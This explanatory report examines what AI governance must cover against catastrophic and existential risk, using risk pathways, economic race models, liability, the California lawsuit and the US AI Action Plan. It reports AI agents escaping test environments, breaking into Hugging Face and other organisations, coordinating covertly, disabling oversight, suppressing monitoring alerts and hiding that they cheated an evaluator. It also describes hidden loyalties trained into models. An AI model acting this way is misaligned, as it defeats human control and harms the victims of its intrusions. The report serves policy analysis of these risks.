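# What a governance policy must cover to address catastrophic and existential risk from advanced AI

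## What are catastrophic and existential risks from AI, and what would an adequate policy have to do?

The governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, institutions and agreements that governments use to influence how companies build and use the most capable AI systems. These systems are general-purpose models. A single model can write software, advise on laboratory work and analyse documents, and when it runs as an "agent" it can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Specialists call the most capable models at any given time "frontier models", and laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Only a few companies, called developers, train these models.

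Many governments' main AI policies are plans for growth, which aim to attract investment, spread the technology through the economy and keep the country competitive. They may well achieve these aims, but whether they also protect people from the worst harms AI could cause depends on what those harms are, how they might come about and which parts of the problem a policy has to address.

### From fifty casualties to the loss of the future

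Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, but there is no agreed threshold for "very large". Several US laws and bills, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, set it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets it far higher, at harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Chin treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk.

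Extinction would kill about eight billion people, some 160 million times the legal threshold. Even that ratio understates the difference, because after an accident that kills 60 people, investigators can look for the cause and legislators can change the rules, while after extinction nobody could do either. Survivors who had permanently lost the power to govern themselves would be in much the same position.

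The low legal threshold is still useful because it makes developers plan for disasters that have some precedent. An attack that shut down a payment network for a week might cross the $1 billion damage threshold without killing anyone. But such a law covers existential risk only formally, because extinction would also exceed 50 casualties. A developer could prepare carefully for a billion-dollar accident without ever considering an irreversible catastrophe.

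### How harm on that scale could happen

Five pathways account for most of the concern. The chain of events for each is an illustration, and none is a forecast.

Misuse is the easiest risk to picture. In one scenario, a small group wants to start an epidemic but has no trained biologist. It evades an AI model's safeguards and gets the advice an expert would have given. The group produces a pathogen and releases it in a city, and travellers carry it abroad before health authorities recognise the outbreak. The attempt could fail at several steps, because the group might not get the materials or might botch the laboratory work.

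Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for high scores during training, and the agent learns to get them in ways nobody intended, including by concealing what it did. Under pressure from competitors, the developer uses the agent for the company's own research and gives it broad access to computing resources. By the time staff notice a problem, copies are running on machines the developer does not own, and attempts to shut them down fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) names three conditions for such an outcome: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to do so, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity.

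Advanced AI could lead to conflict between states even if no criminal misuses it and no system malfunctions. For example, one of two nuclear-armed states might conclude that the other is months away from AI that would give it lasting military superiority, and sabotage its data centres. The other might take the sabotage as the start of a war and retaliate. The first state's belief about what AI will soon do is enough to start this escalation, even if the belief is false.

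People who try to seize a state have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse. The main worry about extreme concentration of power is that AI could remove this check. For example, a few people inside a developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them. If the government and the armed forces then adopted the model for daily work, it could carry out the group's orders in a political crisis while reporting to everyone else that all was normal. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have trained simple hidden objectives into models. But nobody has established that such tampering would work in practice, and some researchers expect security measures to prevent it.

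Humans could lose influence gradually, without a single decisive event. Firms would hand purchasing, hiring and planning to AI systems because rivals that do so have lower costs, and government ministries would follow. The people who used to do the work would lose the skill to check it. Decades later, voters and officials would still have formal authority over these systems but would be unable to understand them, or to switch them off without serious disruption. Some evidence supports the early steps. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. They regard the step from individual effects like this to society-wide ones as highly speculative.

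### What the evidence settles

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a common account of these risks. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it may miss important developments since then because the field moves quickly.

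Bengio and colleagues treat it as established that AI models can give detailed, relevant help with biological weapons. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such a weapon.

Nobody has settled how far good advice from an AI model can turn a novice into a threat. Early trials compared people using a model with people using only the internet and found little or no effect. A later trial found that a model helped substantially, though on proxy tasks. Sceptics argue that an attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Weapons treaties and national security law constrain the experiments that could resolve the dispute, and publishing the results could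 be dangerous.

The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer because attacks leave traces. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and how much of the recent rise in attacks, if any, is due to AI.

The report had only limited laboratory evidence on loss of control. Models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes every other test result less reliable. Bengio and colleagues still concluded that the systems of late 2025 lacked the capabilities to cause a real loss of control, and that models showing such behaviour typically failed in basic ways or got caught.

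Experts disagree sharply about whether AI could cause human extinction. Some think it plausible, while others hold that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The House of Lords Library also records disagreement about when, if ever, the risk will become significant. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. That figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Amodei has both expertise in the technology and a commercial interest in it.

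Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma." Acting early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. METR (2026), a research organisation that investigated the case, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had never meant to release.

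The damage was modest. The agents obtained limited private data and some of Hugging Face's internal credentials, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. California has since gone to court over the incident. The late detection is more troubling than the losses. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. An OpenAI team had noticed related behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a first security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signals.

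OpenAI was not alone. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. A newspaper list, Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, gives these further cases:

- Between April and July, Anthropic's Claude models accessed the systems of three organisations.
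- In May, a model from Google's Gemini family breached three companies.
- In June, an OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. (ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes the same target as a national healthcare database and the access as a hack.)
- In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

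METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. Manifold, a security company that sells protection against such events, lists 59 public cases between July 2025 and September 2026, and IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median delay of 70 days before disclosure. Both totals include only publicly disclosed incidents, and neither can be converted to a rate without knowing how many agents ran without trouble.

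The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the UN General Assembly, offers two interpretations of these events in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The first, which the panel calls the default, is that the company neglected basic cybersecurity. The second and more serious is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. The two are compatible, and the facts support both. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards on tasks that called for hacking, so the case is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would do the same. But no person directed the individual steps, as the panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, points out, and the agents also tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator.

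The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI arguably lost control in this sense for some days in July. It did not lose control under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, because staff stopped the runs and quarantined the model once they understood what was happening. After this incident, the report's reassurance that misbehaving models get caught early is out of date. The probability of an irreversible loss of control remains about as uncertain as before, and the panel declines to estimate it.

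### Six tests for a policy

The pathways and incidents suggest that a policy has to cover the items listed below. The list was compiled for this report, and no government uses it as a set.

1. *It names the hazard.* The policy identifies the severe outcomes it is meant to prevent. A general commitment to "trustworthy AI" gives an official no reason to look for a hidden loyalty or an engineered pathogen.
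2. *It reaches where the hazard arises.* A rule that begins at public release would have missed the model behind the Hugging Face attack, which existed only for internal use.
3. *It binds developers.* They face legal duties with consequences for a breach. The accord that leading US companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is, as AP notes, voluntary.
4. *Someone independent checks.* An outside body can examine non-public evidence. The early signs in the OpenAI case lay inside the company for weeks.
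5. *Someone can stop a system in time.* This takes both legal authority and the practical means to use it, within days or hours.
6. *It holds across borders.* Agents reached a foreign government's portal in June, and a pathogen would travel further.

Published proposals only partly match this list. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposes three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to secure compliance. It also calls for external scrutiny and monitoring after release. These measures cover the first four tests well, but the paper focuses mainly on national regulators and gives less attention to emergency powers and to what happens abroad.

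The 2024 article *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Yoshua Bengio and another group of co-authors, is closer on both points. It recommends that governments be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt that development if worrying abilities appear, and it calls for international agreements. It also calls for developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. The six tests don't include research funding. Research may matter more than any rule if the technical problem proves hard, but a government can fund it generously and still have no authority over a dangerous system.

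The tests are biased toward risks that come from a developer and that the state can remedy, such as misuse and loss of control. They fit less well when a government itself seizes power or starts a conflict, and the fifth test is of little use against a gradual loss of influence, where there may be no particular system to stop.

The six tests also assess what a policy covers and leave open how strict it should be. A light policy could pass all six with a short list of duties for a few companies, modest inspections and a narrow power to suspend a model, backed by an agreement with other states. A policy that regulated hiring software in detail but ignored what developers do before release could fail most of them, even though it was much heavier. People who agree on all six tests can still disagree about how much risk to accept and how much benefit to give up to reduce it.

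## Would markets, competition and liability produce enough safety by themselves?

Developers already have some reasons to be careful. Customers avoid software that misbehaves, many of the people who build the models are afraid of them, and a disaster could ruin the company that caused it. If these reasons were enough, a government could leave catastrophic risk to developers and concentrate on growth. Whether they are enough depends on how much of a disaster's cost the developer would bear and on what its rivals would do if it slowed down.

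### Who gains and who pays

Suppose a developer can release a powerful model now or spend another six months testing it. An early release brings in revenue and raises the company's value, with nearly all the gain going to its owners and staff. If the model then helps someone start an epidemic, nearly all the victims will be people who never dealt with the company. The owners can lose no more than they invested, because shareholders are not personally liable for a company's debts. Since they receive much of the gain but bear only a small part of the expected harm, an early release can be profitable for them even when it makes society worse off. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality, and it is the standard argument for regulating pollution.

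US agencies that write safety rules value an average American life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones uses this figure to estimate what reducing AI risk is worth to the public. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. US GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so removing the risk would be worth more than the country's entire annual output. That $100,000 would protect perhaps 40 remaining years of life. Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income annually could be appropriate if the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years.

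At $100,000 each, avoiding a 1% chance of extinction is worth $34 trillion to about 340 million Americans. The owners of a developer worth $1 trillion would pay about $10 billion, roughly 1/3,400 as much, to avoid a 1% chance of losing the whole company. They would also die in an extinction, but avoiding that risk is worth only the same $100,000 to each of them as to everyone else. Jones concludes that there are "huge externalities to the actions taken by the A.I. labs" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement would make some people better off and nobody worse off.

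Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same problem in how companies prepare for accidents. A firm that slows down or keeps emergency capacity in reserve bears the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone, including its competitors, so each firm has a reason to wait for others to act. Firms also resist precise commitments because vague ones leave them more room to bargain with regulators. Nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds for AI lie, and this uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avert a climate catastrophe. When they don't know where the threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among players who would prefer to cooperate.

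### A race in which caution loses

The externality would exist even with a single developer. Competition adds to it, because a developer that slows down may only lose the lead to one that does not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it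 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than a rival's win, so its expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and loss are equal, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or take full precautions if that number is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams each choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. No team wants this outcome, but none can prevent it by being careful alone.

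Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster at μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

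In the model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams and more enmity between them. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety. The risk always falls as μ, the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting in deciding who wins, increases, because cutting corners then gains a team less. When μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can even make the race safer, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners.

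These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has a single race with a single chance of disaster, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can learn from failures. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but a reader points out in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, that a team may need a fair amount of safety to build anything that works. The same reader suggests adding a government regulator, which the model lacks.

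The most debatable assumption is the level of enmity. If a disaster means extinction, a developer should greatly prefer the success of even a rival it dislikes. With five teams and an enmity of 0.1, the formulas give a risk between zero and 40%, depending on what the teams know. The upper end is still alarming, though far below 83%. The danger of the race therefore depends partly on how the companies see each other, and founders who started a company because they thought the others reckless will have an enmity above 0.1.

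### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model. When every team in that model knows all the capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a team with no lead takes no precautions. Anthropic still takes many precautions, but it made the most expensive one, pausing, depend on its position in the race. Mengesha describes a related provision in Anthropic's proposals that lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer crosses a capability threshold without them.

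Events that summer and autumn suggest the opposite. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training, and the company then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety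 tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Companies in a pure race would not have done this. The shelved release is the strongest evidence in their favour, because OpenAI gave up a launch because of its own tests, before any customer had used the model. But the pauses began only after agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic were also in trouble at the same time, so each could slow down without losing much ground to the other. The companies themselves chose what to pause and when they had done enough to resume. Embarrassment can evidently make a developer careful after a visible failure. Preventing an irreversible catastrophe would require the same care before the first failure, but the one explicit promise to pause at that stage was abandoned under competitive pressure.

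### How much risk would society accept?

If the benefits of AI are large enough, a well-informed public might still want developers to take quite a lot of risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers the choice facing a planner who counts everyone's welfare and has no stake in any company.

In the simplest version, AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in recent US history, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or six times annual consumption per person. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained, so the planner uses the AI. As people get richer, the value of life rises relative to consumption, and the planner stops using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, the loss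 is equivalent to 12% of consumption from the beginning, so the planner never uses the AI.

How soon the planner stops the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter called γ (gamma). At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, raising consumption 55-fold, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, welfare approaches a ceiling as people get richer. The planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. At γ = 3, the total risk is 2%.

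Jones's richer model has one moment of danger, when society adopts the AI, and the planner goes ahead if the risk is below a cutoff. Here AI may also halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, or deliver unlimited consumption:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
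| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If welfare has an upper limit, even unlimited wealth justifies hardly any more risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives do justify more risk, because extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so the planner can weigh one directly against the other. The case for accepting great danger therefore depends mainly on better medicine.

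The effect of giving more weight to future generations depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If it doesn't, the cutoffs fall because losing the future counts for more. At γ = 3, the cutoff falls to 0.9% even with unlimited consumption. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoffs rise above 90% because future generations would live longer too.

Jones calls the annual risks in his simple model "completely made up", and he lists important omissions. His planner cannot invest in safety, or get the same benefits later by waiting until the technology is less dangerous. The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would consider extinction much worse. A cutoff of 29% is therefore the most a planner would accept if there were no safer way to get the same benefits.

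In his 2025 paper, Jones fills part of this gap by taking the arrival of AI as given and estimating how much to spend on making it safer. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over a decade, of which society can eliminate at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that avoidable risk. On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which still leaves a risk of 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best spending level is 8.3%. These figures leave out future generations. Counting one more generation, equal in size to the present population, raises the 15.8% figure to 29.5%. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

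Because most of the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations that varied them, with extinction risk ranging from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, mostly when the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

The weakest input to these models is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Eight per cent of US GDP is more than $2 trillion a year, and the field probably could not use that much well. Still, in these models, a society that puts the usual dollar value on its members' lives would normally spend far more on safety than a company has a financial reason to. Jones leaves the choice of policy open but raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

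### Making the developer pay

Liability is the remedy that interferes least with the market. A developer that has to compensate the people it harms has a reason to prevent the harm. The company, which knows its models best, can choose the precautions, so no official needs to know which ones work. A negligence rule requires the victim to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful, so it also has a reason to consider whether the activity is worth doing at all.

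Insurance can strengthen the effect. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge careless developers more and may send its own inspectors. A company that cannot get cover at any price also learns that its plans may be too risky.

Liability works as long as the developer can pay. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 billion in damage can compensate its victims in full. Suppose one of its projects has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected cost to society is $10 billion. But the company can lose no more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $100 million, a hundredth of the social cost. A $1 billion precaution that removed the danger would save society ten times its cost in expectation, but the company would have no financial reason to buy it.

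Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available for compensation, but only up to what insurers can pay. Insurers also set premiums from past losses, and there is no record of losses from AI catastrophes. They rely on accidents happening independently, but a flaw in a widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. No court would remain to award damages after an extinction. Even after an epidemic, liability would be hard to prove, because a court would have to trace the pathogen to a group of people and establish that a model's advice helped them succeed.

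Some changes could strengthen liability. Courts could charge a developer more than the actual damage when a small accident might easily have been a huge one, so that it pays in part for the catastrophe it risked. A company could post a bond in advance, and Mengesha proposes that it should forfeit the bond if it fails to act when one of its own declared warning signs appears. The law could also hold the people who run the company personally liable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit over harm to ChatGPT's users in which the Florida Attorney General's Office wants the court to do this to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Personal liability may make executives more careful, but it adds little money when the damage runs to trillions. The first two changes require a court or an agency to estimate how bad an accident could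 have been, or to decide whether a company ignored a warning, and liability was supposed to avoid the need for such regulatory judgements.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. His office made the externality argument in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), saying that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from the company's unsafe experiments.

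California's suit against OpenAI rests on two legal grounds, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

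The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites these two laws but not SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The complaint may still rely on SB 53, because plaintiffs can use the ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other statutes.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta calls the Hugging Face intrusion the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. He also notes, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that OpenAI reported finding internal agents that could suppress monitoring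 alerts.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. Pusateri has a point, since Anthropic's and Google's models also broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, but this is a better argument for a rule that binds every developer than for leaving OpenAI alone.

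No court has ruled on the allegations. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November but repeated only the claim that OpenAI had ignored red flags and put speed ahead of safety.

California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would owe $400,000 in total. The count could be much higher, but the other remedies matter more. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a victory would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). In effect,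 a judge would then be writing safety rules for one company after the accident, and California took four months after the attack just to file the suit.

California deserves credit for suing OpenAI, because another state that gained as much from the AI industry might have delayed. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026. Half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

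Two proposals in Congress would make such cases easier to bring. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat), and the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat). Both would create a right to sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents. Hacking is a sensible place to begin, because most break-ins cause damage that a large company can pay for. But creating or clarifying a right to sue does not enable a defendant to pay more than it owns. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any federal AI law uncertain.

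### The case for growth and competition

People who would leave developers largely alone can argue that delaying AI also causes deaths. In Jones's model, AI halves a death rate of 1% a year, which would save 40 million lives annually in a world of eight billion people. A two-year delay would therefore result in 80 million deaths, the same as the expected number from a 1% chance of extinction if one counts only people alive today. The poor would lose most from waiting, and the people who worry most publicly about AI are seldom poor. Jones notes that people with low consumption would rationally accept bigger gambles for higher living standards than the rich would.

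Growth may also pay for protection, since a richer society can afford better hospitals, stronger computer defences and more safety research. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to be in great danger but too poor to spend enough on reducing it. If so, growing faster could be best, because it would end this period sooner. In Jones's models, however, growth also weakens the case for growing faster, because the richer people are, the less extra income is worth to them compared with staying alive.

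The calculation about delay is a serious argument against a long halt, but a much weaker one against ordinary precautions. By the same arithmetic, holding a model back for a month would mean about 3.3 million more deaths, and the delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.04 percentage points. Whether a month of testing would do that is unknown. But 3.3 million is an overestimate unless the delayed model is the one that halves the death rate, and most models are not.

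Defenders of the market also argue that accidents hurt companies. A company cannot sell an agent that ignores its instructions, skilled staff can leave an employer they think reckless, and a scandal can lead to investigations and lawsuits. All of that happened to some degree in 2026, and OpenAI shelved a model partly for a fault that would have bothered any customer. These pressures are strongest for common, visible faults in products on sale. They are weak for a model that exists only inside the company, because it has no customers, and for a danger so rare that a careless company may look like a careful one for years.

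The hardest argument to answer is that if a careful country slows its developers down, a careless one may build the most powerful systems first, leaving the world less safe than if nobody had intervened. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support, since a team with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions when all capabilities are known. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a rule applies only to the leader and reduces its lead to 0.2, its safety level also drops to 0.2, unless the rule itself guarantees a higher one.

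But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions, and domestic competitors can prevent that. An American company that is a year ahead of every Chinese developer but only a week ahead of another American one has, in practice, a one-week lead. A duty that binds all domestic developers equally keeps them in the same order and lets them use the national lead for testing. In the model, halving the enmity between two rivals improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Proposals to pace development jointly rest on this reasoning.

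## What do AI plans built for growth and competitiveness provide against catastrophe?

Most leading AI developers are American, so US federal policy matters more for catastrophic risk than any other country's. The White House published its main AI plan, the *AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. The plan's official page says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and promises that the country will win.

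The plan has three pillars. The first removes regulations, funds research and spreads AI through business and government. The second speeds up permits for data centres, power plants and chip factories. The third promotes exports of American AI to allies and keeps advanced chips from rivals. Each pillar contains measures relevant to protection against severe harm, though none is devoted to it. Several of these measures are better than the plan's talk of dominance suggests.

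### Severe risk in the Action Plan

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), held in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, states that the most powerful AI systems may soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It therefore recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". It also recommends that the agencies that would do this work hire leading AI researchers.

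The plan's research proposals are relevant to loss of control. Technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which the plan presents as a problem for military use, where lives are at stake. It proposes a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme on interpretability (understanding how a model works inside), control and resistance to attack. Better control methods would be just as useful to a company whose AI agents conceal what they are doing. The plan does not specify a budget for this work.

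The plan is strictest on biosecurity. Every institution that receives federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The plan calls for enforcing this rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The rule would be a real obstacle to a group that has good advice from an AI model but still needs the materials. But the duty falls on the funded institutions, so a private group without federal money could still buy from a supplier that skips these checks.

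Other measures deal with theft and accidents. The government would write security standards to protect military and intelligence data centres from attacks by the most capable foreign states, and would help developers guard against hackers and disloyal staff. Agencies would add AI failures to their plans for responding to cyber incidents.

The plan's recommendations don't require developers to do anything before they train, use or release a model. CAISI needs a company's cooperation to test its model, and no agency gains the power to delay a release if the results are alarming. Under the plan, CAISI would look for backdoors in foreign systems, but a developer's own staff could plant a secret loyalty in an American one. The recommendations do not mention extinction or AI systems escaping human control. They encourage developers to publish model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model,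 but leave the decision to each company. Open weights help researchers and small firms, but nobody can recall them if someone later finds that the model helps with weapons.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the plan is also only a set of proposals to federal agencies. President Trump signed three executive orders alongside it to put parts of it into effect. They covered data-centre permits, exports of American AI and alleged ideological bias in models that the government buys, but not biosecurity, control research or evaluations for dangerous capabilities. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), Congress later used the defence act for 2026 to create a committee under the Secretary of Defense to assess where AI is heading and what risks it brings. The committee's report is due by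 31 January 2027.

CSET describes the early reaction as largely positive, perhaps because the plan adopted many ideas from the people and companies that had answered a public consultation. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* approves of the plan's emphasis on having the government evaluate national security risks. Some people who worry about extinction were also pleased, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who disliked the rhetoric about a race but thought the recommendations were pretty good. Others with similar worries called the plan necessary but insufficient, or even a source of global risk.

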